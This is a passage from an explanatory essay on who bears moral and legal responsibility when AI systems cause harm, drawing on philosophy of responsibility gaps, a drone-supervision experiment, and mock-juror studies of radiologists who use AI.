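The phrase "in a position to understand" is a bigger weakness. The hospital could argue that the surgeon met this condition because the manual mentioned phone calls on page 43. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to study whether people can carry out their tasks in practice and feel motivated to do so. On that reading, a manual that the surgeon has no time to read does not put her in a position to understand. A regulator would still have to set a test, such as whether she could correctly predict how the agent would rank ten sample patients.

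### What if the blame belongs to many people?

A harm can result from many small failures. The analyst, database staff and commanders in the Minab case may each have contributed without understanding the whole process. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

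This is a good answer when people in the chain had identifiable duties and failed to carry them out. The engineer should have disclosed the role of phone calls, and the manager should have tested the agent and allowed more time for review. Each can answer for their own failure without taking all the blame. Sparrow's problem remains only if everyone did their job properly and the machine still caused a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

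Dividing responsibility may also make people less careful, because they expect others to catch their mistakes. The engineer in the example took less care for this reason. The tracing condition guards against this by requiring at least one person who understands the system and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted that person to prevent harm as well as answer for it afterwards.

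### Do responsibility gaps exist?

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's argument flawed and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. One reason to doubt his argument is that people choose to use machines they cannot fully predict. A hospital that does so knowingly accepts a risk, much as the officer with the artillery does. Sparrow considered this reply but thought that holding the officer responsible became unfair as machines grew more independent, because the officer could be punished for something they had no power to prevent.

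The law offers a partial solution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require little more than having caused the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A court could therefore order the hospital to compensate the woman's family even if nobody deserved punishment. After being compensated, the family might still want to know why she was in 90th place.

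The doubters seem mostly right about current systems. In the waiting-list case, the engineer knew about the fault and the manager could have had the agent tested, so the harm was foreseeable. The gap arose because the hospital and the developer had given the knowledge and the responsibility to different people. They could have closed the gap without making the agent less autonomous.

### How responsible operators feel

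Designers may also affect whether operators feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 online participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. After each one, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI blocked the actions it considered unsafe, which left participants with one, two, four or six to choose from, depending on their group. A safe action was always available in the first nine rounds, but every action in the last round led to a crash.

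Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible for the crash than the others. The number of actions accounted for more than a third of the variation in these ratings, as calculated from the published statistics. Ratings did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions.

The number of actions did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the developer, and had only a small effect on how much they assigned to the AI. Operators who had no real choice therefore accepted less of the blame without clearly shifting it to anyone else.

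The restriction also made decisions safer, but only when it left participants a single action. These participants chose better and faster than the others, while those with two actions did no better than those with six. Participants with one action could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice, because rejecting the only available action would not have saved the drone.

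They concluded that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in the last round every action led to a crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice. Participants who could pick from several actions still felt more responsible than those who had only one, although they had no more power to save the drone. A designer could exploit this by adding useless options to make operators feel responsible, which would make them more likely to take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

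Participants with several actions also chose wrongly more often before the last round, so they had probably caused more crashes and may have had those in mind when they rated their responsibility. The study therefore cannot show how much of the difference in ratings came from having a choice in the final crash. The participants also had no professional duty to protect anyone, unlike a surgeon or an officer.

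Faas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salatino and colleagues as evidence that an AI's behaviour heavily influences what people decide in morally difficult situations. An operator may then feel that a decision was their own even though the AI strongly shaped it.

### How jurors assign blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Courts do not rely on philosophers' definitions to decide who caused a harm. In a US malpractice trial, for example, the jury's common sense can determine whether a doctor has to pay damages.

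Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors treat a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. The 1,334 participants, all adults living in the US, read about invented lawsuits, including one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, report that participants answered only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

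| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Results were similar for a radiologist who had missed lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient 78.7% of the time when the AI had found the cancer, and about 65% when the AI had also missed it or the radiologist had not used AI.

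Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI was right, because the radiologist had a warning and rejected it. But they judge only the case that went wrong and do not see the false alarms the same radiologist correctly rejected, which could have led to needless treatment if accepted.

Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. In another version of each case, the AI found the abnormality but participants also read that half of its alerts were false. This also helped the radiologist, according to Cheng and Shroff. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. The 1% figure may have helped for a different reason. If the AI is nearly always right about the scans it clears, jurors may have concluded that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

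Both error rates are easy to misread. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 20 scans, 10 of them correctly. Half of its alerts are false. It is wrong about only 10 of the 980 scans it clears, or about 1%, but those 10 are half of the scans that show bleeding. A lawyer who gave jurors only the 1% figure could lead them to think the AI is almost perfect.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist looked both before and after the warning, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for the extra look or for the independent judgement,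 and the study cannot separate the two.

Reading a scan twice takes more time and may not make the radiologist more accurate, as Fogliato's experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested. A hospital that adopted double reading mainly to impress jurors could better protect its radiologists in court without helping patients.

Fear of blame may also make doctors defer to AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because being wrong will count against them. Patients then get unnecessary follow-up tests. If half of an AI's alerts are false, a good radiologist should reject about half, but each rejection carries a legal risk that agreement does not.

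These were short written cases, not trials with witnesses, lawyers and deliberating jurors. They are better evidence of which way AI shifts blame than of how many lawsuits a radiologist would lose.

### Matching responsibility to control

The simplest proposal is to give operators only duties they can carry out. Judging by Devitt's conditions for blame, operators need accurate information, the authority and ability to intervene, and freedom from pressure to comply. They also need training so that they know what to look for. All of this takes time, and the EU's AI Act sets no minimum for it.

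In the waiting-list case, spending two minutes checking each change would take a surgeon two hours every Monday. If the hospital cannot spare her for that long, the agent could send her only the patients who would drop more than 20 places and those whose recorded symptoms have got worse but who have not moved up. Ten such patients a week would take her 20 minutes. The screen could show the symptoms and phone calls behind each move, and let her hold a patient's place until someone has called them.

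The hospital could also limit what the agent may do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, so that the cars never have to. Similarly, the hospital could forbid the agent to move anyone down the list whose symptoms have got worse.

In an interview in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, a researcher says interfaces should make it harder for people to hide behind a machine. For example, the approval screen could name the patients who will wait longer, instead of giving only the number of changes. This would help if the surgeon had enough time to act on what she saw. Otherwise it would mostly make her feel worse about decisions she could not change.

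Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that human factors researchers use to study difficult decisions. The interviews could reveal that an operator feels responsible for something nobody has given them the power to change. As the drone experiment suggests, researchers would need to compare the answers with what the operator could really have done. Devitt also wants militaries to assess the psychological risks of working with AI, as they would other workplace hazards.

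The people who buy the system and decide how fast its operators must work should answer for those decisions too. Before using the agent, the hospital could record who chose the ranking policy, who accepted the test results and who decided how much time the surgeon would have. Whoever gave the surgeon ten seconds per patient should have to explain why, but a surgeon who had plenty of time and ignored a clear warning should answer for that herself.

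Developers may try to avoid their share of the responsibility. Utah made Doctronic responsible for its prescribing system, but the law professor Brian Sheppard told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI companies to be in a better position to "immunize themselves from liability". A hospital could refuse a contract that leaves its surgeons to answer for faults only the developer could have found. If it accepts such a contract, it should tell the surgeons before asking them to approve the list.
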